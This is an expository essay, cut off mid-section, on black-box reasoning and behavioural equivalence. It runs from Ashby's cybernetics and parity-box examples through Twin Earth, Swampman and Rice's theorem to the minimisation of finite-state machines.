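# Black-box reasoning: what follows when two systems behave identically

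## Black boxes and the inference from one system to another

A black box is a system that people study only through its inputs and outputs. Its inside may be hidden, as in a sealed device or a living brain, or visible but ignored. Black-box reasoning means drawing conclusions from the inputs and outputs alone. Engineers, doctors, psychologists and philosophers of mind all do it.

One form of black-box reasoning involves two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs. Somebody who knows a good deal about one of them, perhaps from having built it, asks how much of that knowledge holds for the other. For example, someone who has taken a pocket calculator apart and seen how it multiplies might find that another make gives the same answers. They would be right to expect the same answer for 12 times 12, but could easily be wrong to conclude that the second calculator multiplies in the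 same way. It is difficult to say exactly what separates the two conclusions.

The idea of a black box is older than the name. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed studying any object by examining its output and how that output relates to its input. They defined output as any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input as any outside event that modifies the object. *N-Terminal Switching Circuits* (1951), a paper on electrical switching, described a circuit as a black box with terminals and shafts on the outside. Later writers, though, keep returning to a chapter by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby.

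### Levers, dials and the protocol

Ashby wrote *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) for biologists who wanted to use cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He traced the black box to electrical engineering, where an engineer gets a sealed box with terminals and has to work out what he can about its contents. Sometimes the box was real, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought the problem was far more general. A doctor faces it when testing the speech of a brain-damaged patient, and so does a child learning which way to turn a door handle.

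To assume as little as possible, Ashby imagined a box that had just fallen from a flying saucer. An experimenter could prod it, shine a light on it, photograph it, take its temperature or do endless other things to it. The experimenter must therefore first choose which inputs to apply and which outputs to record, even if the choice is arbitrary and provisional. Ashby then replaced the chosen inputs with levers and the chosen outputs with dials. The experimenter is then like a ship's engineer, who moves the controls and reads the effect on the engines from a row of pointers.

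The experimenter gets a record in time order, which Ashby called a protocol. For the saucer box, it starts at 11.18, when the experimenter does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch marked K and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 he accidentally pushes a button marked "!", and the box warms up by 20°C.

Ashby also gave a barer specimen, with two input states (α and β), four output states (f, g, h and j) and seventeen entries. It begins αg, αj, αf, αf, αf, βf, βh. Anyone can sort its sixteen steps by asking which output came next after each combination of output and input:

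| Present output | Next output under α | Next output under β |
|---|---|---|
| f | f | h |
| g | j | never tried |
| h | j | h |
| j | f | f |

The steps never contradict one another, so the experimenter can predict what the box will do from any combination in the record. One cell stays empty because the experimenter cannot return to g to try β. The box showed g only at the start, and nothing in the table leads back to it. Ashby called such states inaccessible.

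The table is more useful than the raw list, but it contains no information that the seventeen entries lacked. Ashby generalized this, claiming that all knowledge obtainable from a black box comes from re-coding the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". He made the claim on the condition that the inputs and outputs are given. An experimenter who adds a thermometer or a screwdriver changes the set of inputs and outputs and will collect a different protocol. The claim also covers only knowledge that comes from the box itself. Ashby noted that an experimenter studying a machine made on Earth has often met boxes of the same class before and can use that outside knowledge to investigate more efficiently.

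### One behaviour, many insides

Later in the chapter Ashby described two machines. In the first, the experimenter turns an axle, which pulls through a spring on a heavy wheel. The wheel dips into a trough of liquid, whose drag grows in proportion to the wheel's speed, and a dial shows how far the wheel has turned. The second machine is a circuit. The experimenter sets a voltage, which drives current through a coil, a resistor and a capacitor in series, and a meter shows the total current that has passed.

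Write w for the input and z for the output. With suitable scales on the dials, both machines obey the same equation:

a · d²z/dt² + b · dz/dt + c · z = w

In the mechanical system, a stands for the inertia of the wheel, b for the friction of the liquid, and c for the stiffness of the spring. In the circuit, a is the inductance of the coil, b is the resistance, and c is one divided by the capacitance. If an engineer adjusts the parts until the three numbers match and starts both machines from rest, any sequence of inputs produces the same readings on both output dials. Ashby wrote that when the middle of each machine is covered, the two are "indistinguishable throughout an infinite number of tests applied".

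The circuit is useful when an engineer needs to know how the wheel will respond, but the wheel is too massive to test or nobody has made it yet. An electrician can assemble the circuit, feed in the same inputs and read off the answer. Ashby pointed out that people already did this and called it building an electrical model. He called machines related in this way isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one relabelling of states turns the description of one into that of the other. He also warned that an isomorphism may hold only over a certain range. For example, a real spring deforms if someone twists it far enough, and after that the circuit no longer predicts how it behaves.

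The wheel and the circuit are different mechanisms with the same behaviour. Ashby relied on Claude Shannon, the American mathematician and engineer, for the claim that there are always more such mechanisms, and listed Shannon's paper *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) among his references. Ashby's example was a network of relays (switches worked by electromagnets) that must conduct if and only if relays X and Y both have power. The obvious design puts one X contact and one Y contact in a row. Ashby drew two other networks that do the same job and said that indefinitely many more were possible.

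Circuits with different numbers of contacts can behave identically. In *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, Shannon (1938) represented circuits in algebra, with a plus sign for two contacts in series. One of his theorems is X + X = X. A second X contact wired in series with the first opens and closes along with it, so the circuit conducts exactly when it did before. The same is true of a third contact, or a thousandth. These extra contacts are only padding, but the differences can also be less obvious. In one example, Shannon simplified an expression with thirteen contacts to one with six, and the two circuits conduct under exactly the same conditions.

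A circuit's wiring diagram determines what the circuit does, but any number of diagrams can fit a description of what a circuit does, so the solution to the problem of finding a diagram from a description "is not unique", as Shannon put it.

In *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, a discussion of what an observer of a black box can know, Nizami (2020) concludes from Ashby's pair that the mechanisms "become irrelevant". That is fair if the only question is what the dials will read. But the mechanism mattered to Shannon, who wanted to find the circuit with the fewest contacts for a given job. A circuit with thirteen contacts costs more than one with six and has more places where a fault can occur.

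### The terms

These examples contain all the notions that the rest of the argument needs, and it helps to fix them now.

The **interface** is the set of inputs an experimenter may apply and outputs he may record, and he must settle it before comparing two systems. Shannon likewise defined networks as equivalent only with respect to a stated set of terminals. Two circuits can match at terminals a and b and still differ at a third terminal, c.

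The **mechanism** is whatever inside the system produces its outputs: the wheel and spring, or the coil and capacitor.

The **state** of a system is what it retains from past inputs that can affect its later outputs. Ashby used the word more broadly, for any recognisable condition of a system, and he was interested in how a system looks to an observer who cannot see part of that condition. Suppose a calculator prints 1 or 2 depending on which way a spot on a magnetic tape is magnetised, and an operator magnetised the spot ten minutes ago by closing a switch or leaving it open. An observer who can see the tape explains the printout by the tape's current condition, while one who cannot see it has to refer to the switch ten minutes ago and will say that the calculator has a memory. Ashby concluded that memory is partly a relation between a system and an observer. In the terms used here, the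 magnetised spot is part of the calculator's state in both cases, but only the first observer's interface includes the tape.

The **behaviour** of a system is the complete rule that gives its output for every possible sequence of inputs. The rule has to cover sequences because a system may have state, meaning that it retains something from earlier inputs, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, whom Nizami discusses, called a machine trivial if a given input always produces the same output. A list of inputs and their outputs is enough to describe such a machine. Some systems also vary in ways that no record of past inputs can explain. Ashby advised experimenters to look first for a variable they had missed, as a chemist might find that traces of chloride explain an erratic reaction, and otherwise to settle for regularity in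 the averages. For systems that vary in this way, the behaviour gives the probabilities of the outputs.

Two systems have **behavioural equivalence** at a stated interface if they behave the same way there for every possible input sequence. This is a stronger condition than agreement on any finite set of tests. In Ashby's account of the strict version, two machines are equal if no later test of their behaviour could reveal that someone had accidentally swapped them.

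### The inference

The inference can now be written down in its rough form:

1. A and B behave alike.
2. A has some property.
3. So B has that property.

We can call this inference **transfer**. Ashby's two machines show that it can't be valid for every property, because the mechanical system contains a wheel and the circuit that behaves exactly like it does not. But the engineer who uses an electrical model to predict the wheel's behavior also relies on transfer, and he gets the right answer. So whether transfer works depends on which property step 2 mentions, and stating the exact conditions requires more precise terms than "behave alike" and "some property".

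### Three boxes that report on parity

For example, three boxes each receive a string of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. Each box has a dial that reads "even" or "odd" and is supposed to show whether the number of 1s so far is even. Before any input, the dial reads "even" because zero is even. The interface consists of the input symbols and the dial reading.

The **toggle box** stores one bit. A 1 flips the bit, a 0 leaves it alone, and the dial displays it.

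The **tally box** stores the whole history of inputs. After each new symbol, it recounts all the 1s from the beginning and sets the dial. Its store has to grow without limit, which is impossible for a physical device but allowed in this example.

The **table box** contains a lookup table, which stores an answer for each input sequence and computes nothing else. The table has one entry for the empty history, two for histories of one symbol, four for histories of two, and so on up to 1,048,576 for histories of twenty. All 2²¹ − 1, or 2,097,151, entries are correct. From the twenty-first input on, the table has no entries and the dial always reads "even".

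Here is what happens in each box when the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1:

| History so far | Dial on all three boxes | Toggle box stores | Tally box stores | Table box looks up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | even | even | (nothing) | entry for the empty history |
| 1 | odd | odd | 1 | entry for 1 |
| 10 | odd | odd | 10 | entry for 10 |
| 101 | even | even | 101 | entry for 101 |
| 1011 | odd | odd | 1011 | entry for 1011 |

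An experimenter who followed Ashby's method would sort the toggle box's protocol into four rules. A 0 leaves "even" and "odd" unchanged, and a 1 turns each into the other. The tally box follows the same four rules however many symbols it receives, so the two boxes are behaviourally equivalent at this interface.

The table box also yields the same four rules for up to twenty inputs. When each box receives a 1 followed by twenty 0s, the toggle box and the tally box correctly read "odd", but the table box reads "even". Half of the 2,097,152 possible histories of twenty-one symbols contain an odd number of 1s, and the table box gets all of those wrong. It is therefore not equivalent to the other two unless the interface itself stops every run at twenty inputs.

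Now suppose that someone has opened the toggle box and knows how it works. Its dial will still be correct after a million inputs. It uses one bit of storage, however long the run, never counts anything, and keeps no record of the order in which the 1s and 0s arrived. If a technician flips the stored bit, every later reading will be wrong until someone flips it back. Which of these facts are also true of the tally box, and which are true of the table box?

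## Which conclusions carry over between systems that behave alike

The tally box will also give the right reading after a million inputs, because it follows the same four rules as the toggle box. It has little else in common with the toggle box, and by then it holds a million symbols instead of one bit. After more than twenty inputs, the table box differs from the toggle box even in its readings.

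If a technician changes one stored symbol in the tally box, every later recount is off by one, so the dial stays wrong until someone changes the symbol back. Flipping the bit in the toggle box has the same effect, but nobody could have learned this from the dials. A box that kept three copies of its bit and displayed the majority would pass every test at the interface and still read correctly after a technician flipped one copy.

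So a conclusion can be true of both boxes without following from the fact that they behave identically. The rough version of transfer needs another premise for the conclusion to follow.

### The valid form

1. A and B are behaviourally equivalent at interface I.
2. P is invariant under equivalence at I. That is, whenever two systems are equivalent there, either both have P or neither does.
3. A has P.
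4. So B has P.

In symbols, with X ~ Y for "X and Y are equivalent at I", premise 2 is:

for all systems X and Y, if X ~ Y, then P(X) if and only if P(Y)

Put A for X and B for Y. Premise 1 gives A ~ B, premise 3 gives P(A), and P(B) follows.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. The other premises are about two particular systems, while premise 2 is about every pair of equivalent systems, including ones that nobody has built. A single counterexample refutes it. P is invariant exactly when a system's behaviour at the interface determines whether it has P.

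The argument's form is valid, so anyone who has the facts about A right but reaches a false conclusion about B must be wrong about equivalence or invariance. Inferring that the table box will be right after a million inputs relies on a false premise 1, because the table box isn't equivalent to the toggle box. Inferring that the tally box stores one bit relies on a false premise 2, because storing one bit isn't invariant.

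The remaining mistake is using "equivalent" in two senses, which is harder to spot because both premises sound true. Suppose an experimenter runs the toggle box and the table box on twenty inputs, finds no difference, and calls them equivalent. He then says, correctly, that equivalent systems always give the same readings, and concludes that the table box will always be right. In the first premise, "equivalent" means agreeing on those twenty inputs. In the second, it means agreeing on all inputs, and neither meaning makes both premises true.

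Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007), in *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, call biological operations functionally equivalent if they produce the same outcome relative to a goal. They discuss the enzyme RNase P, which has different versions in the bacteria *E. coli* and *B. subtilis*. A European team had found that each version could replace the other in living bacteria without loss of function, at least under standard growth conditions. In the test tube, however, the two versions need different metal ions, and only the *B. subtilis* version forms pairs. A biologist who inferred from "functionally equivalent" that the enzymes needed the same metal ions would be applying a result from one interface, the living cell, to another, the test tube.

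### Equivalence is weaker than identity

Leibniz's law states that if A and B are the same thing, then whatever is true of A is true of B. Suppose a stockroom mistakenly lists one calculator under two inventory numbers. A clerk who discovers the mistake can copy every fact about the calculator from the first entry to the second, including its weight, its purchase date and the scratch on its case, without checking which properties carry over.

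Two calculators that behave alike are still two separate machines, so a conclusion about one carries over to the other only if it concerns a property shared by every system with the same behavior. This is easy to forget because "behave identically" sounds like "are identical".

### What a proof from behaviour proves

If a proof that system A has property P uses only facts about A's behaviour, it also proves that every system B equivalent to A has P. If we replace A with B throughout the proof, every premise remains true because A and B have the same behaviour, so the conclusion must also be true.

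For example, feed the toggle box any string of symbols and then feed it the same string again. The dial must now read "even", because the whole run contains exactly twice as many 1s as the string, and the dial is always right. This proof mentions nothing inside the box, so it covers the tally box too, and nobody has to open the tally box or test it. (The table box also happens to read "even" after every doubled string, but the proof doesn't cover it, because it isn't always right.)

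The rule also helps catch bad arguments. If B is equivalent to A and lacks P, then any supposed proof of P from A's behaviour is faulty. For example, the argument "The toggle box always answers correctly, so it stores one bit" is faulty because the tally box also always answers correctly but stores far more than one bit. The error is easy to miss because the premise and the conclusion are both true of the toggle box.

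The argument fails even if nobody could build the tally box, because an engineer could easily build a box with two bits, one that tracks parity and one that flips after every input and affects nothing.

The substitution shows that the argument is faulty but not where. The missing premise is that the box has no more storage than it needs. That may be a reasonable guess if the maker wanted to save money, and behaviour can be evidence about mechanism in this way, but the guess relies on knowledge about manufacturers that the dials don't provide. Instead of adding the premise, we can weaken the conclusion. A box that always answers correctly must store at least one bit, because it has to be in different states after an odd history and an even one. Otherwise it would give the same reading in both cases when the next 0 arrived. This weaker conclusion follows from behaviour alone, so it is true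 of the toggle box, the tally box and the two-bit box.

### Sorting the properties

The schema leaves open which properties are invariant, and that depends on the interface. For an interface with only the input symbols and the dial, some of the harder cases come out as follows:

| Property of the toggle box | Must every equivalent box share it? |
|---|---|
| What the dial will read after a given history | Yes |
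| How long the dial takes to change | No, unless the interface includes a clock |
| How much memory the box uses | No, although each box needs at least one bit |
| Who built the box | No |
| Whether the box is stolen property | No |

Future readings carry over only if the two boxes have had the same inputs. If the toggle box has already received a 1 and the tally box has received nothing, then after a 0 to each, the toggle box reads "odd" and the tally box reads "even", although the boxes are still equivalent. In systems that vary at random, only the probabilities carry over. Two boxes that each simulate the toss of a fair coin are equivalent, but seeing heads on one does not help predict the next toss of the other.

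Whether running time is an invariant property depends on the choice of interface. Suppose the tally box takes a microsecond to recount each stored symbol. After a million inputs it needs a second to update its dial, while the toggle box is as fast as before. An experimenter with a stopwatch could tell them apart. If the interface includes the stopwatch, running time is invariant, but the two boxes are no longer equivalent, so its invariance doesn't help anyone transfer conclusions between them. Adding an instrument to the interface can make more properties invariant and leave fewer systems equivalent.

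No instrument will help with the last two rows. If a forger copies a banknote atom for atom, the copy is still a forgery because of who printed it. Shops and vending machines would accept both notes, and chemists would find no difference between them. A central bank that had both would know from the matching serial numbers that one was forged, but couldn't tell which by examining them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* uses a penny to explain the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. An exact duplicate of a penny must have the same shape, which is intrinsic, but need not be in the same pocket, which is extrinsic. A system's memory use is intrinsic, so an exact duplicate must share it, but a system that only behaves the same way may not. Origin and legal status are extrinsic, so even an exact duplicate can differ in them.

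### Twin Earth and Swampman

Whether a property is intrinsic can be controversial. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the meanings of many words depend on the speaker's surroundings. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes isn't H₂O. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, Oscar, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth both use the word "water" and have the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. Putnam held that Oscar's word applies to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

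His reason was that people use "water" for any liquid that is the same as the stuff they usually call "water", and finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a lot of science. An English speaker in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

The story has a small flaw, because human bodies are mostly water and so the two men couldn't be exact duplicates. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. On a Twin Earth where people had switched the two words, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Putnam would mean beech when he said "elm". If Putnam was right, the same word can apply to different things even when exact duplicates use it, so identical behavior doesn't show that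 two systems' words apply to the same things.

One could instead insist that "water" covers any liquid enough like water to drink and sail on, in which case both Oscars mean the same thing. Externalism is the view that the contents of thoughts depend partly on surroundings. It is the more popular position, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, but internalists such as David Chalmers and Gabriel Segal have developed accounts of "narrow" content, which duplicates would share. Brie Gertler argued in 2012 that no way of separating internal from external properties sorts the rival views correctly, and that philosophers should drop the issue for better-defined questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*.

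Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, published a more extreme case in 1987, in which the two systems differ only in their history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell him from Davidson. But Davidson claimed that Swampman can't recognize the friends, since he has never met them, and can't mean anything by "house", since he never learned the word. He doubted that Swampman had any thoughts at all, though he allowed that Swampman could acquire them in time by interacting with the world.

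It is hard to deny that Swampman doesn't remember the house, because remembering a place requires having been there. The claim that he has no thoughts is weaker, and many philosophers reject it. The dispute matters most for teleological theories, which hold that the content of a mental representation depends at least partly on functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. If functions come from a history of evolution or learning, Swampman has no functions, and so his thoughts have no content. Critics find this so implausible that they treat it as a refutation of the theories. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and David Papineau have replied that their theories are about real organisms, so an imaginary creature is irrelevant to them.

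Davidson also warned against concluding too much from such cases, using sunburn as an example. A sunburn is a condition of the skin, but only the sun can cause one. Another person's skin could be in exactly the same condition from a different cause and not be sunburned. A property can therefore belong to a thing and still depend on how the thing came to have it. People who reject Davidson's verdict on Swampman hold that an exact physical duplicate of a thinker would think. It doesn't follow that anything that behaves like a thinker also thinks. Whether behavior is enough is also a question for understanding and experience.

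### Rice's theorem

A computer program's text describes its mechanism. Its behaviour consists of what it returns for each input and which inputs make it run forever. Computer scientists call a property semantic if it depends only on this behaviour, so semantic properties are the same as invariant properties. For example, "returns 0 for every input" is semantic, while "contains an if-statement" is not.

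Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, states that all non-trivial semantic properties of programs are undecidable. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) calls a property non-trivial if it is neither true of every computable function nor false of every one. A property is undecidable if no algorithm, given the text of any program, can always determine correctly whether the program has it.

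Parity can illustrate the proof. Suppose a checker could read any program and always tell whether it reports parity correctly. For any program Q and input i, we can write a new program that first runs Q on i, discards the result, and then reports the parity of its own input. If Q finishes on i, the new program reports parity correctly. If Q runs forever, the new program never reports anything. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether Q finishes on i. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input (this is the halting problem), so the checker can't exist.

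Even someone who can read every line of two programs has no general method for establishing premise 1, because whether two programs are equivalent is also undecidable. The theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct, and it doesn't apply to devices with a fixed, finite memory.

If a checker answers yes or no for every program, and gives each answer to at least one program, then there must be two programs with exactly the same behaviour that get different answers. The property it detects is therefore not invariant, so identical behaviour does not justify transferring its verdict from one program to another.

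### Is there a fact about which task a machine is doing?

The proof of Rice's theorem uses a reduction to show that anyone who could solve the checking problem could use the solution to solve the halting problem. *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, a post on LessWrong, uses the idea of reduction to argue for a very strong view of equivalence. People often dismiss a machine by claiming, for example, that it isn't writing poetry but only predicting the next piece of text. The post argues that if two tasks reduce to each other, asking which one the machine is "really" doing is meaningless.

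Task X reduces to task Y if, for every algorithm that solves Y, there is a second algorithm that solves X by interacting with the first, and the pair doesn't use much more time, memory or other resources than the first needs to solve Y. A version of this definition for physical machines includes energy, hardware and money among the resources.

In simple cases this is convincing. If the toggle box's dial is relabeled to read "yes" for odd and "no" for even, there seems to be no fact about whether it detects odd totals or detects even totals with the labels reversed. The author thinks that all talk of computation is like this. The same string of bits in a phone could represent a number, a word or a date, and nothing in the phone's physical state determines which. When people say that a calculator adds, they mean that someone who wanted to add could use it for that. On this view, anyone who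 grants that a computer multiplies matrices has no good reason to deny that it recognizes dogs.

However, the second algorithm, the translator, may do the work itself. For example, an echo box has a dial that shows the last symbol it received. A translator can get parity out of it by tracking parity in a bit of its own and sending the box a 1 for odd and a 0 for even. A different translator can get the last symbol out of the toggle box by checking whether the dial has just changed. Both need only one extra bit and a little extra time, so by the post's definition the two tasks reduce to each other, and it should be meaningless to ask whether the echo box is really reporting parity. But the parity clearly comes from the translator, not the echo box.

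One of the post's readers found the same problem in an example about the poet Rilke. Copying a poem seems to reduce to writing one, because a person can copy a page while Rilke writes a different poem, and together they need little more effort than Rilke would alone. The author answered that there was no reduction, since Rilke might be unable to copy a poem that someone handed him. But the definition doesn't require Rilke to do the copying.

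In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an argument about waterfalls. A waterfall turns each of its possible initial states into a different final state. Suppose it turns s₁, s₂ and s₃ into t₁, t₂ and t₃, and someone wants it to compute the rule that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. If he labels the initial states 1, 2 and 3 and the final states 2, 3 and 1, the waterfall "computes" the rule. With enough states, the rule could be a chess program. Some philosophers have concluded from this that what a system computes is always relative to an observer.

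Aaronson argues that anyone who tried to play chess with the waterfall would need an efficient way to turn a position into an initial state of the waterfall and to read a good move off its final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem without the waterfall. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't, with similar time and memory requirements. The conjecture is unproven, but it is hard to see how the waterfall could be useful.

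Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty in defining the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If the translator may also use polynomial time, every problem in the class counts as hardest, because the translator can ignore the other algorithm and solve the problem itself. One common remedy is to limit the translator to memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes that a claim of equivalence between two computations is empty unless someone can translate between them with means too weak to solve either problem.

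The parity example shows why limiting the translator helps. If the translator can relabel symbols and readings but has no memory, it can still turn "even" into "odd", so the relabelled toggle box passes. It can no longer compute parity from the echo box's reading, which depends only on the last symbol.

Another reader of the post objected that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly, and that when the match is partial, the two descriptions lead to different predictions in unfamiliar conditions. The author accepted that every such description fails under some conditions. People say that a desktop computer multiplies matrices, for example, even though it wouldn't do so inside the sun's corona.

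Even with a weak translator and an exact match, it can be unclear what "doing X" refers to. One commenter recalled that before machines could play chess, people thought it would take general strategic thinking that would be useful in many other fields. Then programmers wrote chess algorithms that played very well and were no use for anything else. Another commenter replied that nobody claims chess engines think strategically, but that it would be foolish to claim they only search through possible moves and don't really play chess. These comments are compatible because "plays chess" names a task, which any machine does if it answers its opponent's moves with legal ones, while "thinks strategically" describes a way of choosing moves. Two machines can make the same moves in every game even if only one of them thinks strategically.

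## What complete behaviour reveals about the inside

The behaviour of a correct parity box is enough to prove that it stores at least one bit. Automata theory, the mathematical study of machines that change state as inputs arrive, extends that argument to other deterministic systems. Suppose someone knows a box's complete behaviour. No experimenter could observe all of it, because there are infinitely many input sequences, but the assumption gives an upper limit on what anyone could learn from the outside.

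### Merging states

Two states of a system are **equivalent** if every possible sequence of later inputs produces the same outputs from both. This includes the empty sequence, so their present outputs must also match.

The toggle box has two states, one for each value of its bit. The dial reads "even" in one and "odd" in the other, so the states aren't equivalent and can't be merged.

The tally box has a different state for every history it might have stored, so it has infinitely many. Take the states after 0 and after 11. The dial reads "even" in both. If three more 1s arrive, the totals become three and five, which are both odd. Whatever arrives later adds the same number of 1s to each total, so the readings will always agree and the two states are equivalent. The same reasoning covers any two even histories and any two odd ones. An even history and an odd one can't be equivalent, because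 the dial already tells them apart. We can therefore merge all the even histories into one state, E, and all the odd ones into another, O:

| Merged state | Dial | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | even | E | O |
| O | odd | O | E |

This is the toggle box, with E and O in place of the two values of its bit.

When equivalent states are merged, it is always clear which state comes next. If two states produce the same outputs for every future input sequence, they do so for every sequence that begins with a 1, so the states that follow them after a 1 must also be equivalent.

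A machine is **minimal** if no two of its states are equivalent and every state can be reached from the start by some input sequence. The second condition excludes states that only tampering could produce. For example, a toggle box might have a jammed state in which the dial reads "odd" forever. No sequence of 0s and 1s leads to that state, so it doesn't affect the box's behaviour.

The table box reduces to a different machine. To look up the history it must store it, which takes 2,097,151 states for histories of up to twenty symbols and one more for everything longer. Histories with the same length and parity are equivalent, so these reduce to one state for the empty history and two for each length from one to twenty, or 41 in all. The state for longer histories merges with the one for even histories of twenty symbols, because in both cases the dial reads "even" from then on. The table box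 needs 41 states where the toggle box needs two because it must count its inputs in order to go wrong at the twenty-first.

Anyone with a finite list of a machine's states can find the minimal machine mechanically. Saranakomana (1975), in *Experiments with Finite State Machines*, demonstrates the procedure on a machine with nine states and three inputs. The procedure starts by grouping the states that give the same output for each single input. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups under the same input, and repeats this until no group splits.

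| Round | Groups of states |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 3, 5, 7, 8} {2, 4, 6, 9} |
| 2 | {1, 3, 5, 7, 8} {2, 4, 6} {9} |
| 3 | {1, 3, 5, 7, 8} {2, 4} {6} {9} |
| 4 | {1, 3, 8} {5, 7} {2, 4} {6} {9} |
| 5 | no change |

State 9 leaves its group in round 2 because input c takes it to state 7, whereas c takes 2, 4 and 6 to states in their own group. State 6 then leaves because input b takes it to 9. Input a takes 5 and 7 to state 6, so they leave next. Once a round changes nothing, no further splits are possible, and the minimal machine has five states. Every earlier round adds at least one group, so the procedure always ends, and the number of rounds also limits how long a test must be to distinguish two states.

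### The same minimal machine for every equivalent system

Someone who knows only a system's behaviour can group histories instead of merging states. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) explains that there is no point in distinguishing two histories if the result is the same whatever input comes next. This test uses only inputs and outputs. Each group of histories becomes one state of the minimal machine, so the behaviour alone determines that machine.

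Edward F. Moore published a version of this result in 1956. A closely related theorem is named after John Myhill and Anil Nerode, and Nerode's paper on the subject, *Linear automaton transformations*, appeared in 1958. The theorem concerns machines that answer only yes or no, a simplified kind of black box that Rabin and Scott also studied in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*. It states that a finite machine can give the right answers if and only if the histories fall into finitely many groups. Peyrière's *Moore machines duality* (2021) gives a simple method for minimising machines with other outputs and an elementary proof that the smallest machine exists and is unique.

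Two deterministic systems with the same behaviour have the same minimal machine, apart from the names of its states.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, set out the construction in modern notation. They write a system as

S = (X, x₀, δ, o)

Here X is the set of internal states, x₀ is the starting state, δ(x, i) is the state that follows x after input i, and o(x) is the output in state x. If w is a finite sequence of inputs, δ*(x, w) is the state that the system reaches from x after the whole sequence. The future behaviour of x is then

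bₓ(w) = o(δ*(x, w))

and two states are equivalent under this condition:

x ~ y if and only if bₓ(w) = b_y(w) for every w

The sign ~ now relates two states of one system, where earlier it related two whole systems. If R is the set of states that inputs can reach from x₀, the minimal machine is

Can(S) = R / ~

which means R with each group of equivalent states merged into one. Kanai and Ma call it the canonical functional structure of S. Their theorem is that if S and T have the same behaviour, then Can(S) ≅ Can(T), where ≅ means that a renaming of states turns one machine into the other.

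To prove this, let B(u) be the output after history u, and let B_u be the rule for later outputs, defined by B_u(v) = B(uv). If u takes the system to state x, the future behaviour of x is B_u. Two reachable states are therefore equivalent exactly when the histories leading to them have the same rule, so merging equivalent states leaves exactly one state for each distinct rule. The set of rules depends only on B, which S and T share.

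Kanai and Ma illustrate the theorem with a four-state parity machine. It is the two-bit box from earlier, in which one bit tracks parity and the other flips after every input, and it too reduces to E and O. They propose using the construction to state functionalist theories of consciousness, but don't claim that the construction itself is new.

Minimal machines also give a way to check equivalence. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for programs, but *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) points out that anyone who has the lists of states for two finite-state machines can minimise both and compare the results.

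The result depends on determinism. Some automata have several possible next states for the same input, and finding the smallest automaton of this kind is much harder, according to *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019). For random processes, Kanai and Ma describe a related construction, the ε-machine, which groups histories that give the same probabilities for the future. It is the smallest model that predicts the process and is unique under suitable assumptions.

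### What must be inside the box

Every box has at least as many reachable states as its minimal machine. A memory of n bits can be in at most 2ⁿ states. Five bits allow only 32 states, so anything that behaves like the table box needs at least six bits.

Some behaviours require infinitely many internal states. Suppose a box must read "balanced" exactly when it has received equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Three 0s restore the balance after three 1s but not after four, and similarly the box must be in a different state after each of the histories 1, 11, 111 and so on. If a box gave the right reading after every history, we could conclude without opening it that its memory had no fixed limit.

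The result also guarantees that the reachable states of every correct parity box, including the toggle box and the tally box, fall into two groups. A 0 always keeps the box in its current group, and a 1 always moves it to the other.

A box that reports the parity of the 1s need not store it in any particular part. Suppose a box has two bits, one that flips after every input and one that flips only after a 0, and its dial reads "odd" when the bits differ. The first bit records whether the total number of inputs is odd, and the second records whether the number of 0s is odd. Determining the parity of the 1s requires both bits. This box has the same four states and transitions as the two-bit box with a separate parity bit, so even the full list of states and transitions doesn't reveal how a machine divides its memory among its parts.

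The minimal machine leaves out, by construction, a system's surplus states, what it is made of and how much hardware it uses. Shannon's circuits with thirteen and six contacts store nothing about past inputs, and both reduce to the same minimal machine. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, acknowledge this limit in their own construction, where a system with internal feedback and a sufficiently large lookup table have the same canonical structure if they behave identically at the interface.

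### A hidden variable that grows

Surplus parts can seem harmless because they never affect the output. A pair of simple systems shows why an engineer might still worry about them. The one-variable system obeys

x₁′ = −x₁ + u, y = x₁

where u is the input, y is the output and the prime stands for the rate of change over time. The two-variable system has the same equations and one more:

x₂′ = x₂

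Nothing connects x₂ to the input, the output or x₁.

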